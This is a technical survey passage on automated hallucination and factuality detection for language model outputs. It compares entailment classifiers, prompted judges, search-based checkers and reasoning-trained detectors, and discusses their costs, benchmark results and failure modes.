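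In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) gave 12 language models a document and a statement and asked whether the document supported the statement. Adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved results for all but one model. The researchers suspect that instructions alone cannot cover every edge case. The most useful examples are probably borderline ones from the evaluator's own material, such as a statement that rounds a length or adds a cause the source does not give.

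The main drawback is cost, because the judge has to reread the source for every claim it checks separately. In the MiniCheck experiments, splitting each sentence into smaller facts doubled the cost of checking the 13,000 claims with GPT-4, to $212, and hardly changed its accuracy. Prices have since fallen a great deal, and smaller models have improved. Huang and Lane used GPT-5-mini as their judge, and its results varied less between tasks than those of any trained detector.

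A detector can also use a judge only for the harder claims. *HalluTree* (Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort claims into those that the source states directly and those that require inference. Two small models, LettuceDetect and MiniCheck, checked the direct claims, and GPT-4o checked the rest, so "opened in 1932" would go to the small models and "two years later" to GPT-4o. The average balanced accuracy was 74.6%, compared with 67.2% when the small models checked everything and 72.6% when GPT-4o did. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck scored 76.1% on the same data without sorting, so the main benefit of the arrangement is that people can inspect GPT-4o's explanations.

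### Searching for evidence

All of these methods need a source. If a model answers from memory, the evaluator has to find one. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this with a language model and Google Search:

1. The model rewrites the claim so that it makes sense alone, and drops it if it is irrelevant to the question.
2. It writes a search query for the claim.
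3. It reads the results and writes another query in light of them, repeating this a fixed number of times.
4. It reasons about everything it has found and labels the claim as supported or unsupported.

The quality of the later queries matters. *FactBench* (2024) uses a similar loop, and its prompt gives the model all its earlier queries and results and instructs it to look for new information. Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024) report in *FIRE* that models still tend to repeat themselves. They found that stopping when two queries in a row were nearly identical saved money without making the verdicts worse.

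Xie and colleagues ran SAFE on 559 claims with GPT-4o-mini. The run took over four hours, or about 27 seconds per claim, and cost $0.43 for the language model and $2.93 for searches. At their price of roughly a tenth of a cent per search, the search cost works out to about five searches per claim, however easy the claim was.

FIRE, Xie and colleagues' own method, lets the model choose after each step between giving a verdict and searching again. With GPT-4o-mini, its searches cost $0.20, at about one search for every three claims, and its accuracy was similar to SAFE's. The saving comes largely from claims that the model judged from memory. Judging from memory is reasonable for screening well-known facts, but it leaves no reference to inspect, and the checker may make the same error as the model that wrote the response. Xie and colleagues reviewed 135 failures and attributed 16 to wrong information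 in the model's memory and 30 to missing or inaccurate evidence.

VeriScore saves money by using the claim itself as the only search query and giving the checker the titles, links and short extracts of up to ten search results. Song and colleagues count a claim as supported only if the results support every part of it and contradict none. Annotators found the first result informative for 36% of claims, but the tenth for only 13%.

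Even this is slow for a long response. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFastScore*, calculate that a typical response of 14 sentences and 23 claims needs 14 calls to extract the claims, 23 searches and 23 calls to check them, which takes about 100 seconds. Their alternative searches once for each sentence instead of each claim, then extracts and checks all the claims in a single call to a small trained model. It is 6.6 times as fast, and its scores for individual responses correlate at 0.80 with VeriScore's. That agreement is good enough for comparing many responses during training, but the small model learned from VeriScore's verdicts, including the wrong ones.

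Search extracts are often too short to settle a claim (usually 20 to 40 tokens, according to Wan and colleagues), so FaStfact downloads the whole page and picks out the relevant parts. It still used fewer tokens per response than VeriScore or SAFE (about 5,600, compared with 22,800 and 49,600), because it extracts claims from larger chunks of the response and skips some searches.

### The bridge claims in a search

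Suppose the Harlow Bridge were real and a search-based checker had to check the claim that it is the longest bridge in its county. The claim doesn't name the county, so the first query might find only the county's name. VeriScore would stop at that point, but a checker that can search again could look for the longest bridges in that county. The answer is likely to be in a table, which a short extract would probably cut off, so the checker may have to open the page.

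If the table lists the Harlow Bridge first, the search-based checker labels the claim as supported. The entailment classifier labels it as unsupported because the source has no information about other bridges. Both verdicts are correct, because the classifier measures faithfulness to the source and the search-based checker measures factuality. A search-based checker used to test a summary's faithfulness would accept every true claim, including those the source doesn't support.

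If the table shows a longer bridge, it contradicts the claim. If the search finds nothing useful, the claim is undetermined. SAFE labels both cases as unsupported, so some claims get that label only because the search failed.

The two detectors will probably agree on "two years later". The classifier can find both years in one sentence of the source, and the search is likely to find them in a news report. But a news report may also give the months, and a strict checker could reject the claim if they show that the bridge was shut for little more than a year. So more evidence can change a verdict even when it doesn't conflict with the source.

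### Wikipedia or the open web

FActScore takes its evidence from a fixed copy of Wikipedia instead of a live search, which makes its results reproducible and keeps out most unreliable pages. But a true claim about a little-known bridge may be missing from Wikipedia, so a detector that relies on a fixed collection tends to underrate responses on obscure subjects.

The open web covers more, and it is the only practical choice for recent events or varied questions. But search results change from day to day, and a page may repeat the error that the evaluator is trying to detect. Evaluators can audit the checker's verdicts later if they save the pages it read, with the date, but those pages may still be unreliable.

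A checker can miss the right passage even when it searches a fixed collection. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, tested several systems on four datasets. On a collection of about 5,000 scientific abstracts, the best system's top five results included 73% of the relevant documents. On another dataset, where claims from social media were checked against 394,000 abstracts, the best system found only 12%. Giving the systems the correct evidence instead of what they had retrieved raised the accuracy of their verdicts by 14 to 22 percentage points. When a search-based checker performs poorly, it therefore makes sense to look at the evidence it retrieved before switching to a stronger judge.

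### What each method needs and costs

The table gives approximate costs per 1,000 claims, calculated from 2024 figures from MiniCheck's developers and from Xie and colleagues. The two groups tested different claims, and prices have since changed, so only large differences in cost are meaningful.

| Method | What it needs | Unit it judges | Cost | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment classifier with chunks (SummaC) | Source, threshold | Sentence or claim | $0.07 | A cheap baseline; separating contradicted from undetermined claims |
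| Trained checker (AlignScore, MiniCheck) | Source, threshold | Sentence or claim | $0.02 | Checking large numbers of summaries or sourced answers |
| Word-level tagger (LettuceDetect) | Source, usually the question | Token, joined into spans | 30 to 60 responses per second on one graphics processor | Highlighting errors while a system is running |
| Prompted judge | Source, written rule, preferably examples | Whatever the prompt specifies | $8 with GPT-4 | Smaller evaluations, special rules, difficult claims |
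| Search-based checker (SAFE) | Claims that make sense alone, search access | Claim | $6 with GPT-4o-mini, $17 with GPT-4o | Answers that a model gave without a source |

Researchers now use SummaC and the original AlignScore mainly as baselines. For claims with a source, they tend to use the larger MiniCheck model, LettuceDetect or a prompted judge. For claims without one, they still use VeriScore's single search, now with stronger models such as GPT-5. Replacing the model is easy because the steps stay the same, but it can change the verdicts, so scores from the same method with different models should not be ranked together.

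## Where reference-based detectors fail

A reference-based detector can give a wrong verdict because its reference is incomplete, wrong or out of date. It can also miss the relevant passage or fail to combine evidence, and a trained detector may work badly on text that differs from its training data. Better models can reduce all of these problems except those in the reference itself. For example, no model can tell from the three-sentence bridge source whether the Harlow Bridge is the longest in its county.

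### Incomplete, wrong and outdated references

Wikipedia is the usual reference for biographies, but much of it lacks traceable evidence. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) examined articles about notable people. They found no support in the article body for about 20% of the claims in the opening section, and no support in the cited sources for about 27% of the body claims they annotated. These claims may still be true, especially since the researchers could use only publicly accessible sources. But a detector that uses Wikipedia as its reference accepts all of them, so it marks a Wikipedia error as correct when a model repeats it.

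Fixed references also go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) examined five widely used factuality benchmarks and found that a considerable portion of their samples were outdated. A model that has learned the newer answer can be marked wrong for giving it. Updating the reference answers fixes this but makes old and new scores hard to compare.

When the reference is incomplete, a judge model may treat missing evidence as contrary evidence. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that turns a language model's knowledge into an encyclopedia, forbids this in its judging prompt. The judge can label a claim "refuted" only if the evidence explicitly states something incompatible with it, such as a founding date of 1920 instead of 1850. If the evidence doesn't address the claim, the judge must label it "insufficient". According to the paper, a judge without this rule overstates the rate of false claims.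 The rule would also forbid inferring that an actress wasn't in *Cleopatra* because Wikipedia doesn't mention the role.

This rule accurately labels a claim the reference omits, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true. In some settings that doesn't matter. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks whether a subscription includes priority email support. It counts a "yes" as unfaithful if the company's documents don't mention such support, because plans vary and change and the company needs answers it can trace to its own records. Someone who wants to know whether the claim is true has to consult another reference, which will also have gaps.

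The choice of reference can change scores more than the methods an evaluator is trying to compare. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained the same Llama model with five published methods for improving factuality. None significantly outperformed the original model on their shared tests, and the choice of evidence source affected the scores more than any of the methods did. A reference can also support a claim that is irrelevant to the prompt. In the same study, removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that produced long answers.

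An accurate reference can even support a false response, as with the biography that combined two men called Dick Hanley. Chiang and Lee also describe a biography that mixed three men called John Hemming. Its FActScore was 100%, but checking it against one man's page lowered the score to 71%.

### Overlooking the evidence

A detector can also fail when the reference does contain the evidence. A single verdict doesn't show whether the detector overlooked the relevant passage or misread it. Zhang, Belcak and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, therefore score four steps separately, on 12,000 test cases from summarization, question answering and style transfer (rewriting a text in another style). The bridge answer shows what each step involves:

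- **Claim decomposition:** separate the 2019 closure from the collision.
- **Evidence finding:** pick out the source sentence about the 2019 repairs.
- **Evidence evaluation:** decide that this sentence supports the closure but not the collision.
- **Hallucination localization:** mark "after a collision" in the answer.

Language models struggled mainly with finding evidence. Fine-tuning (further training) on PROBE's own examples substantially improved that step, so this limit isn't permanent. Zhang and colleagues also found that every model did considerably better when it worked through several steps than when it gave a verdict at once. Much of that benefit may come from the explicit search for evidence that PROBE adds. This could explain the apparent conflict with the experiments in which checking a short statement whole worked better than splitting it, since those mainly tested the effect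 of splitting.

Peer reviews of scientific papers are hard to check because the evidence for a remark may be in the paper's methods, a table or an appendix. In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into human-written reviews and tested whether detectors could find them by consulting the reviewed paper. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. Four off-the-shelf checkers, which received passages chosen by a keyword-based search, scored 0.02 or 0.03 on whole reviews and between −0.01 and 0.26 on single sentences.

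Poor retrieval probably explains only part of these failures. Reviews mix factual statements with criticism, and the checkers often confused the two. Reviewers also quote exaggerated claims from the paper, which a detector may flag as the reviewer's own errors. Prompted models did better on sentences, but small mistakes added up over a whole review. GPT-5.2 scored 0.56 on sentences and 0.21 on reviews. It caught 89% of the reviews with inserted errors, but its precision of 55% implies that it also flagged about 73% of the clean ones.

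### Long documents

Evidence may be harder to find in a longer source. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) introduced TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 answers based on supplied texts of up to 94,000 characters. The table compares two of the six detectors they tested.

| Length of source | Fine-tuned Mistral 7B, F1 | Prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet, F1 |
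|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 characters | 0.725 | 0.712 |
| 1,000 to 5,000 characters | 0.702 | 0.722 |
| Over 5,000 characters | 0.504 | 0.621 |

All six detectors did worse on the longest sources. Some of the drop may come from errors in the labels, because people also find long texts hard to check. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect this was due to the long sources, and they collected several votes on each sentence to reduce such errors. F1 also depends on how common unsupported answers are, which may differ between the three groups.

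*Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) reports a different result for questions about long financial documents. The share of hallucinations that its detector missed depended on the type and size of the change that made the answer wrong, and was unrelated to the length of the document or the question. Both results may be right, because F1 also falls when a detector raises more false alarms, which don't affect the miss rate. An evaluator with long sources should therefore report misses and false alarms separately.

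Summaries of novels are even harder to check. *LongNovel* (2026) tests detectors on summaries of texts between 16,000 and 100,000 tokens long. Checkers such as SummaC and AlignScore can read only a short stretch at a time. Searching for the most similar passages can also miss how events connect, because the passages may come from unrelated scenes. The researchers tried matching each part of the summary with a continuous stretch of the novel and accepting the summary only if every part passed. This keeps neighbouring events together, but a single wrong rejection fails the whole summary.

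RAGTruth's documents are too short to reveal these problems. *Fast and Faithful* (2026) introduces a test with documents of 8,000 to 24,000 tokens to find out whether reading the whole document at once improves detection. The document lengths are realistic, but the errors may not be, because the researchers inserted them into half of the responses.

### Combining evidence and reading tables

Some claims can be verified only by combining several passages. In another example from Yu and colleagues, a source describes a 14-day free trial, and a model answers that verified new users can extend it once by seven days. Three sentences together support this answer. One limits the extension to the free-trial plan, one requires users to be new and to verify their identity, and one gives the length of the extension. A detector that checks the claim against two neighbouring sentences at a time labels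 it unsupported, because no pair contains all the evidence.

Their method, RT4CHART, therefore checks each claim twice, first against overlapping chunks of the source and then against the whole source, using the first verdict only as a hint. In the first pass, a contradiction in any chunk overrides support in another, but the second pass can reverse that verdict if a sentence elsewhere resolves the conflict. On 408 RAGTruth responses with corrected labels, RT4CHART had an F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.42 for the best alternative they tested. Most of the gain came from checking separate claims against chunks, and the second pass helped only on some data. RAGTruth's sources are short, so the dataset may contain few claims that depend on distant passages.

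Arithmetic adds another step. If the model had answered that verified new users can have up to 21 days free, the detector would have to find the same conditions and also add 14 and 7. Small checkers such as MiniCheck are weaker on claims that take several steps to verify, which is one reason HalluTree sends inferences to a larger model.

Tables and database records cause a different problem. Huang and Lane tested AlignScore on business descriptions that models had written from JSON records, which store information in named fields. Its sentence-level F1 was 0.29, compared with 0.70 on summaries and 0.75 on biographies. Its precision was 0.25, so three quarters of the sentences it flagged were fine. Huang and Lane suggest that AlignScore missed the support in the records because it had not been trained on JSON. MiniCheck, which builds on a larger model, scored an F1 of 0.49, and a prompted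 GPT-5-mini scored 0.64. LettuceDetect scored 0.72, but it had been trained on records of the same kind.

Broader training can evidently remove much of this weakness. Someone who has to use a small checker could also try converting each filled-in field into a sentence, such as "The restaurant has outdoor seating", before checking it.

### When the error rate changes

A trained detector learns how often errors occur in its training data as well as what they look like. If errors are much rarer or more common in the text it later checks, the detector may mark too much or too little. Huang and Lane built SHAM-Bench to test how well detectors carry over from one kind of text to another. It combines 6,461 examples from six datasets in which people had marked hallucinated spans, and covers six tasks: questions with a supplied source, questions without one, descriptions of structured data, biographies,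 summaries and translations. Where an example had no source, they used GPT-5 to retrieve one.

The datasets differ greatly in how much of the text is hallucinated. Annotators marked an average of 3% of the words in RAGTruth's summaries, compared with 47% in a 2021 set of summaries by Zhou and colleagues.

Huang and Lane tested seven detectors. MiniCheck and AlignScore judge whole sentences, and the other five mark spans. LettuceDetect and PsiloQA label tokens, FAVA writes out the response with the errors marked, and GPT-5-mini follows a written prompt with its reasoning turned on. The fifth is the Llama model that Niu and colleagues trained on RAGTruth. The table gives the span-level F1 of these five detectors on questions and summaries.

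| Detector | RAGTruth questions | Mu-SHROOM questions | FAVABench questions | RAGTruth summaries | FaithBench summaries | Zhou summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth-trained Llama | 0.865 | 0.435 | 0.327 | 0.835 | 0.323 | 0.357 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.833 | 0.463 | 0.242 | 0.695 | 0.307 | 0.559 |
| PsiloQA | 0.072 | 0.556 | 0.210 | 0.053 | 0.225 | 0.547 |
| FAVA | 0.695 | 0.463 | 0.235 | 0.761 | 0.310 | 0.228 |
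| GPT-5-mini | 0.603 | 0.642 | 0.260 | 0.541 | 0.387 | 0.514 |

The RAGTruth-trained model's score falls from 0.865 on RAGTruth's questions to 0.327 on FAVABench's, but 0.327 is the highest score in the FAVABench column, so those questions are hard for every detector. The model's results on Mu-SHROOM and the Zhou summaries are better evidence that it fails to generalize. It comes last on Mu-SHROOM and second to last on the Zhou summaries, well behind the best detector in each case.

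The scoring method also widens the gap between datasets. Huang and Lane appear to calculate F1 for each response, assign a score of 1 when a detector marks nothing in a clean response, and then average the scores. If 80% of a dataset's responses were clean, a detector that never marked anything would score 0.80. High scores on RAGTruth therefore partly reflect credit for leaving clean responses unmarked. This probably explains why they are so far above the span-level F1 of 53% and 59% that Kovács and Recski reported for the same two kinds of detector on that dataset.

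The model trained on RAGTruth predicts low rates of hallucination in summaries because its training summaries had low rates. It does so even on the Zhou summaries, where 91% of responses contain a marked error. The detector trained on PsiloQA marks far too much in text where errors are rare, because 96% of its training examples contain hallucinations. Researchers created those examples by having models answer questions without the context they needed.

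A detector can lead one benchmark and be useless on another. On biographies, PsiloQA marked 99% of the hallucinated words, but only 24% of the words it marked were hallucinated. About 23% of all the words in those biographies were hallucinated, so marking every word would have done almost as well. Yet at sentence level, PsiloQA has the best score of all seven detectors on the Zhou summaries, 0.91, because nearly every sentence there contains an error.

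Huang and Lane warn that balancing hallucinated and clean training examples is not enough to fix this. They recommend including enough hallucinations, especially of rare types, while keeping the share of errors in the data close to what the detector will encounter in use. Adjusting the threshold on a small labelled sample can also help, unless the detector barely distinguishes wrong words from right ones.

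A prompted model doesn't need to be trained on one dataset, and GPT-5-mini's scores varied the least between tasks. But a prompt can also fit a sample too closely. When Huang and Lane automatically optimized the prompt on five examples from each dataset and task, F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.64 on questions with a source but fell from 0.40 to 0.36 on questions without one.

The overall ranking favours detectors trained on RAGTruth, which supplies 41% of the examples. The RAGTruth-trained model has the highest average span-level F1, 0.518, followed by GPT-5-mini at 0.498. This average weights the six tasks equally, and two of them consist entirely of RAGTruth examples. On the other four, GPT-5-mini averages 0.46 and the RAGTruth-trained model averages 0.40.

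### The spans that GPT-5-mini missed

Annotators marked 10,066 spans in SHAM-Bench, and GPT-5-mini marked at least part of 7,542 (75%) of them. Huang and Lane had a newer model, GPT-5.4, sort the other 2,524 by why GPT-5-mini missed them.

| Category | Share of missed spans | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling error | 64% | The source supports the words, or the annotator marked a fragment or duplicate |
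| Overgeneralization | 14% | The response turns one example into a general rule, for instance |
| Unsupported detail | 11% | The response adds a fact, such as "casual" when the record leaves the ambience blank |
| Misattribution | 7% | The response assigns a fact to the wrong person, thing or source |
| Subjective language | 3% | The response adds praise such as "cozy" or "popular" |

If these figures are right, GPT-5-mini genuinely missed only about 900 spans, or 9% of the total. Most of these were subtle changes of meaning, which stronger models may catch.

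That estimate is probably too favourable. Nobody checked GPT-5.4's categories by hand, and it may share blind spots with GPT-5-mini because OpenAI made both. Its "labelling error" category also includes modest inferences, some of which a strict evaluator would count as unsupported. The 75% comes from a lenient measure, since one shared word counts as an overlap. When GPT-5-mini marked too much text, it included 23 extra words on average. The analysis covers only missed spans, not supported text that GPT-5-mini wrongly marked.

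Huang and Lane did not check the quality of the original annotations, and the datasets have different rules for how much text to mark. The Zhou data, 38% of the benchmark, comes from systems that predate modern language models. Huang and Lane expect the ranking of detectors to hold despite these problems. That is doubtful for detectors trained on RAGTruth, because they have learned its annotators' conventions and mistakes, and repeating these counts as correct on its test examples. Yu and colleagues found many unmarked errors when they relabelled RAGTruth.

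### Artificial and natural errors

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) explains that natural hallucinations are fairly rare, hard to predict, different for each model and expensive to annotate. Many researchers insert errors into correct text instead. If they change the bridge's opening year from 1932 to 1942, they know exactly which word is wrong without paying an annotator. Belikova and Rykov also describe semi-natural hallucinations, which models produce themselves under conditions that encourage mistakes, such as PsiloQA's unanswerable questions.

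Artificial errors can be much easier to detect than natural ones. Chen and colleagues compared HaluEval, for which a model wrote wrong answers on request, with two datasets of natural errors.

| Detector | HaluEval (artificial), F1 | RAGTruth questions (natural), F1 | TRIVIA+ (natural), F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
| Prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 |

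The fine-tuned model was trained on examples from each dataset before being tested on it, so unfamiliar data doesn't explain the drop. Chen and colleagues found that when a language model converted the answers into numbers, the artificial errors formed a separate cluster, while the natural errors were mixed in with correct answers. The fine-tuned model may have learned to recognize the style of deliberately wrong answers instead of comparing answers with the source.

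Other differences between the datasets also help explain the gap. HaluEval's sources are much shorter, and half of its answers are hallucinated, compared with 35% in TRIVIA+. Flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.67 on HaluEval and 0.52 on TRIVIA+. Even so, the fine-tuned model led the prompted one by 17 points on HaluEval and trailed it by 3 on TRIVIA+, so a test on artificial errors can pick the wrong detector.

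The labels on artificial errors are not always reliable either. Chen and colleagues point out that a model may fail to produce an error when instructed to, and that the supposedly correct text may contain unmarked natural errors.

Natural errors can also be harder to locate. For *MedHal-Loc* (2026), three language models marked which words were wrong in 40 medical hallucinations that the paper classes as natural. The models agreed closely, with an average span-level F1 of 0.87, but a human expert who reviewed 18 of the spans fully accepted only one. Most of the errors reversed the whole conclusion, so no particular phrase was wrong. *MedHal-Loc* therefore uses inserted errors for its main test, which gives clear answers but leaves out this common kind of mistake. One expert's review of 18 spans is limited evidence, but it shows that agreement between models can't replace a human check. For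 errors like these, judging the whole claim makes more sense than marking words.

Training on artificial errors can still be useful. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on reviews with inserted errors from one conference, then tested it on 1,161 genuine reviews from another. The model caught all 20 real errors that annotators had found in the genuine reviews. With so few errors, however, a detector that catches only 86% of such errors would still find all 20 about 5% of the time.

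The model also flagged 22.1% of the error-free cases. If that rate is per review, it comes to about 250 false alarms, and only about one in 14 flagged reviews would contain a real error.

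## Detectors that reason before they decide

A detector that writes out its reasoning should be less likely to overlook evidence or fail to combine it. Whether it does better in practice depends partly on the kind of reasoning.

With free chain of thought, the prompt asks for reasoning but doesn't specify the steps. A model checking the bridge answer might go through every detail or only the ones that look odd. With guided reasoning, the prompt sets out the steps, such as finding a source sentence for each claim. With trained reasoning, developers reward a model for correct verdicts over thousands of examples, which changes how it reasons. Reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 have already had this kind of training on tasks such as mathematics and coding, and they reason at length by default.

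### Reasoning compared with a direct verdict

The evidence on free reasoning is mixed. Huang and Lane found that reasoning improved every model they tested both with and without it, with span-level F1 rising from 0.298 to 0.442 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.425 to 0.498 for GPT-5-mini. However, Seo and colleagues found no difference between reasoning and a direct verdict in ClearCheck, a small checker they trained.

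Results on RAGTruth vary too. *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on marking hallucinated spans, and *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested two larger models on judging whole responses. The table gives the scores without and with reasoning, averaged over RAGTruth's three tasks.

| Model | Unit | Precision | Recall | F1 |
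|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Span | 23.5 → 26.2 | 12.2 → 12.3 | 16.0 → 16.2 |
| GPT-4o | Response | 53.6 → 68.3 | 90.9 → 83.1 | 66.2 → 74.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Response | 62.2 → 63.8 | 83.1 → 87.7 | 70.8 → 72.8 |

Reasoning improved GPT-4o's performance by reducing false alarms. Without reasoning, the model flagged so many question-answering responses that only a third of its flags were correct, and reasoning raised that share to half. On the same task, DeepSeek-V3.2 caught more errors with reasoning but also raised more false alarms.

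Training in reasoning explains these differences better than model size does. Qwen3 models have had such training and Qwen2.5-7B has not. Qwen2.5-7B gained almost nothing, but the smaller Qwen3-4B gained a lot in Huang and Lane's test. Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*, compared ordinary versions of two Qwen3 models with versions trained to reason. Span-level F1 was 36.2 for the ordinary 4B version and 43.6 for the reasoning one. For the 30B versions, the scores were 26.5 and 44.8. Their published prompt asks for written steps, so the ordinary versions may also have reasoned, only less thoroughly. GPT-4o is an exception, since it gained eight points without being a reasoning model.

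Reasoning may also help more on harder tasks. ClearCheck judges one statement at a time, whereas a detector that marks spans has to find all the claims in a response and decide exactly which words are wrong. In Dong and colleagues' results, the gap was widest on descriptions of database records, where a model has to compare the text with many separate fields. Yang and colleagues' results don't fit this pattern, because GPT-4o gained 15 points on question answering and only 4 on database records.

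Reasoning may also help less when a model has already learned, from training or from worked examples, how the annotators treat borderline cases. Worked examples helped nearly all the models that Seo and colleagues prompted. An evaluator can test whether reasoning adds anything by running the same labelled sample twice with the same worked examples, once with reasoning on and once with it off.

Such a test is especially useful for current models because the published comparisons are already out of date. The newest commercial model in Yang and colleagues' results is GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced, and they give no score for it with reasoning turned off.

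### Guided reasoning

Eliav, Cattan and colleagues (2025), in *CLATTER*, tested whether a fixed procedure works better than free reasoning. Their prompt takes the model through four steps in a single call. Applied to the last sentence of the bridge answer, the steps are:

1. **Split the claim.** The bridge closed in 2019, the closure followed a collision, and the bridge reopened two years later.
2. **Find evidence for each part.** The model quotes the exact phrase that supports or contradicts it. "Closed for repairs in 2019 and reopened in 2021" covers the closure and the reopening, and nothing in the source covers the collision.
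3. **Label each part.** The closure and the reopening are supported, and the collision is neutral (undetermined).
4. **Combine the labels.** The sentence counts as supported only if every part is, so this one fails.

The prompt also instructs the model to check combinations of parts, which should catch claims that merge two people with the same name, as in the Dick Hanley biography. In the samples that Eliav and colleagues read, models did the check but never found such a contradiction, so it is unclear whether the check works.

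The experiment covered four standard models and four reasoning models, using 500 claims from each of three datasets: ClaimVerify (sentences from AI search engines), LFQA (long answers to questions) and TofuEval (summaries of interviews). Half of the claims were supported, so guessing would give 50%. The comparison prompt contained only the question of whether the document supported the claim, plus an instruction to "think step by step" for standard models. The experiment therefore compared guided reasoning with free reasoning, not with a verdict given without reasoning.

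| Models and prompt | ClaimVerify | LFQA | TofuEval | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, free | 70.9% | 83.0% | 75.0% | 76.3% |
| Reasoning models, guided | 76.1% | 84.4% | 79.7% | 80.1% |
| Standard models, free | 69.3% | 79.0% | 78.5% | 75.6% |
| Standard models, guided | 74.2% | 82.2% | 76.2% | 77.5% |

The reasoning models gained 3.76 points on average and improved in 11 of 12 comparisons. The standard models gained about half as much and lost accuracy on TofuEval. Most of that loss came from Qwen-Plus, which fell by 7.2 points. The other three each fell by at most one point, or five claims out of 500.

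Part of the reasoning models' gain on TofuEval only made up for low initial scores. With free reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.2%, well below the 77.8% of DeepSeek-V3, a standard model from the same company. Guidance raised R1 to 77.0%, still below V3's unguided score.

Eliav and colleagues added the steps one at a time to find out which mattered, using 100 claims per dataset. The table shows their average results for each type of model.

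| Instructions | Standard models | Reasoning models | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free reasoning | 73.8% | 74.5% | 74.1% |
| Split the claim | 71.3% | 75.3% | 73.3% |
| Also use three labels | 73.6% | 76.3% | 75.0% |
| Also find evidence (full procedure) | 76.0% | 76.8% | 76.4% |

Splitting alone lowered average accuracy by 0.8 points and hurt the standard models most. Separating contradicted parts from neutral ones helped, possibly because a model has to read the source more closely to tell them apart. The full procedure, with evidence, was 2.29 points better than free reasoning. This agrees with the PROBE results, in which, of the steps tested, models were worst at finding evidence.

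On this smaller sample, the two types of model gained about equally from the full procedure. Eliav and colleagues' suggestion that reasoning models follow such instructions better is therefore plausible but unproven.

They also read the reasoning of two models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on 20 claims from each of two datasets. The models gave the right evidence for about 70% of the parts when they reasoned freely and about 97% when they were guided. The scoring counted a missing quotation as wrong, so some of the rise came from guided models writing down evidence they would otherwise have left out. The labels on the parts improved less, from 85% to 90% correct for R1 and from 90% to 99% for QwQ.

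Eliav and colleagues also tested a different procedure, in which models write questions about the claim, answer them once from the claim and once from the source, and compare the answers. This raised the reasoning models' average to 78.3% but lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on TofuEval from 79.0% to 65.8%. Because a procedure can make a detector worse, it is worth testing a new one against a plain prompt before relying on it.

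### Rewarding a model for finding the right words

Su and colleagues trained a model to reason about which spans are hallucinated, without prescribing the steps. They first had models without this training attempt each RAGTruth example up to 100 times, and kept the attempt that best matched the human labels. With one attempt, reasoning helped little or not at all, but its advantage grew with the number of attempts. This selection is impossible in practice because it requires the human labels. More varied attempts will also have a higher best score even if their average is no higher. Still, the result shows that the models sometimes reasoned their way to a good answer, and training could reinforce that reasoning.

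Their detector, RL4HS, learned through reinforcement learning with a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same example, and each receives a reward. If the response is clean and the model marks nothing, the reward is 1. Otherwise it is the span F1, measured over characters. The method then computes each attempt's advantage:

*A* = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

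Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

This reward pushes a model toward marking nothing. In an example with invented numbers, a model checks a clean response four times and a response with an error four times.

| Response | Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Marks nothing (two attempts) | 1 | +1.00 each |
| Clean | Marks some words (two attempts) | 0 | −1.00 each |
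| Has an error | Marks nothing (two attempts) | 0 | −0.58 each |
| Has an error | Marks the wrong words | 0 | −0.58 |
| Has an error | Marks part of the error | 0.5 | +1.73 |

Across both responses, marking nothing has an average advantage of +0.21, compared with −0.21 for marking something. When a response has no errors, a model can easily give the exact right answer by returning an empty list. When there is an error, a model that marks the wrong words gets no more reward than one that marks nothing. In Su and colleagues' training runs, precision stayed high while recall gradually dropped.

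Lowering the reward for clean responses from 1 to 0.5 has no effect, because the standard deviation also halves and the advantages stay the same. Su and colleagues instead multiply the advantages for clean responses by 0.5 after dividing by the standard deviation, a change they call Class-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO). In the example, the average advantages become −0.04 for marking nothing and +0.04 for marking something, so the bias nearly disappears.

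| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training, 7B | 54.1 | 47.0 | 50.1 |
| GRPO, 7B | 64.9 | 47.3 | 54.2 |
| CAPO, 7B | 62.9 | 51.2 | 55.9 |
| Supervised training, 14B | 57.4 | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| CAPO, 14B | 61.3 | 56.1 | 58.3 |
| o3, prompted | 43.2 | 63.0 | 51.2 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 30.0 | 71.2 | 42.2 |

Su and colleagues conclude that learned reasoning is highly beneficial, but their comparison changes two things at once. The supervised models learned to copy the annotators' spans without reasoning, while the RL4HS models reasoned and were also rewarded directly on the measure used in the test. A model trained with the same reward but no reasoning would show how much the reasoning and the reward each contributed.

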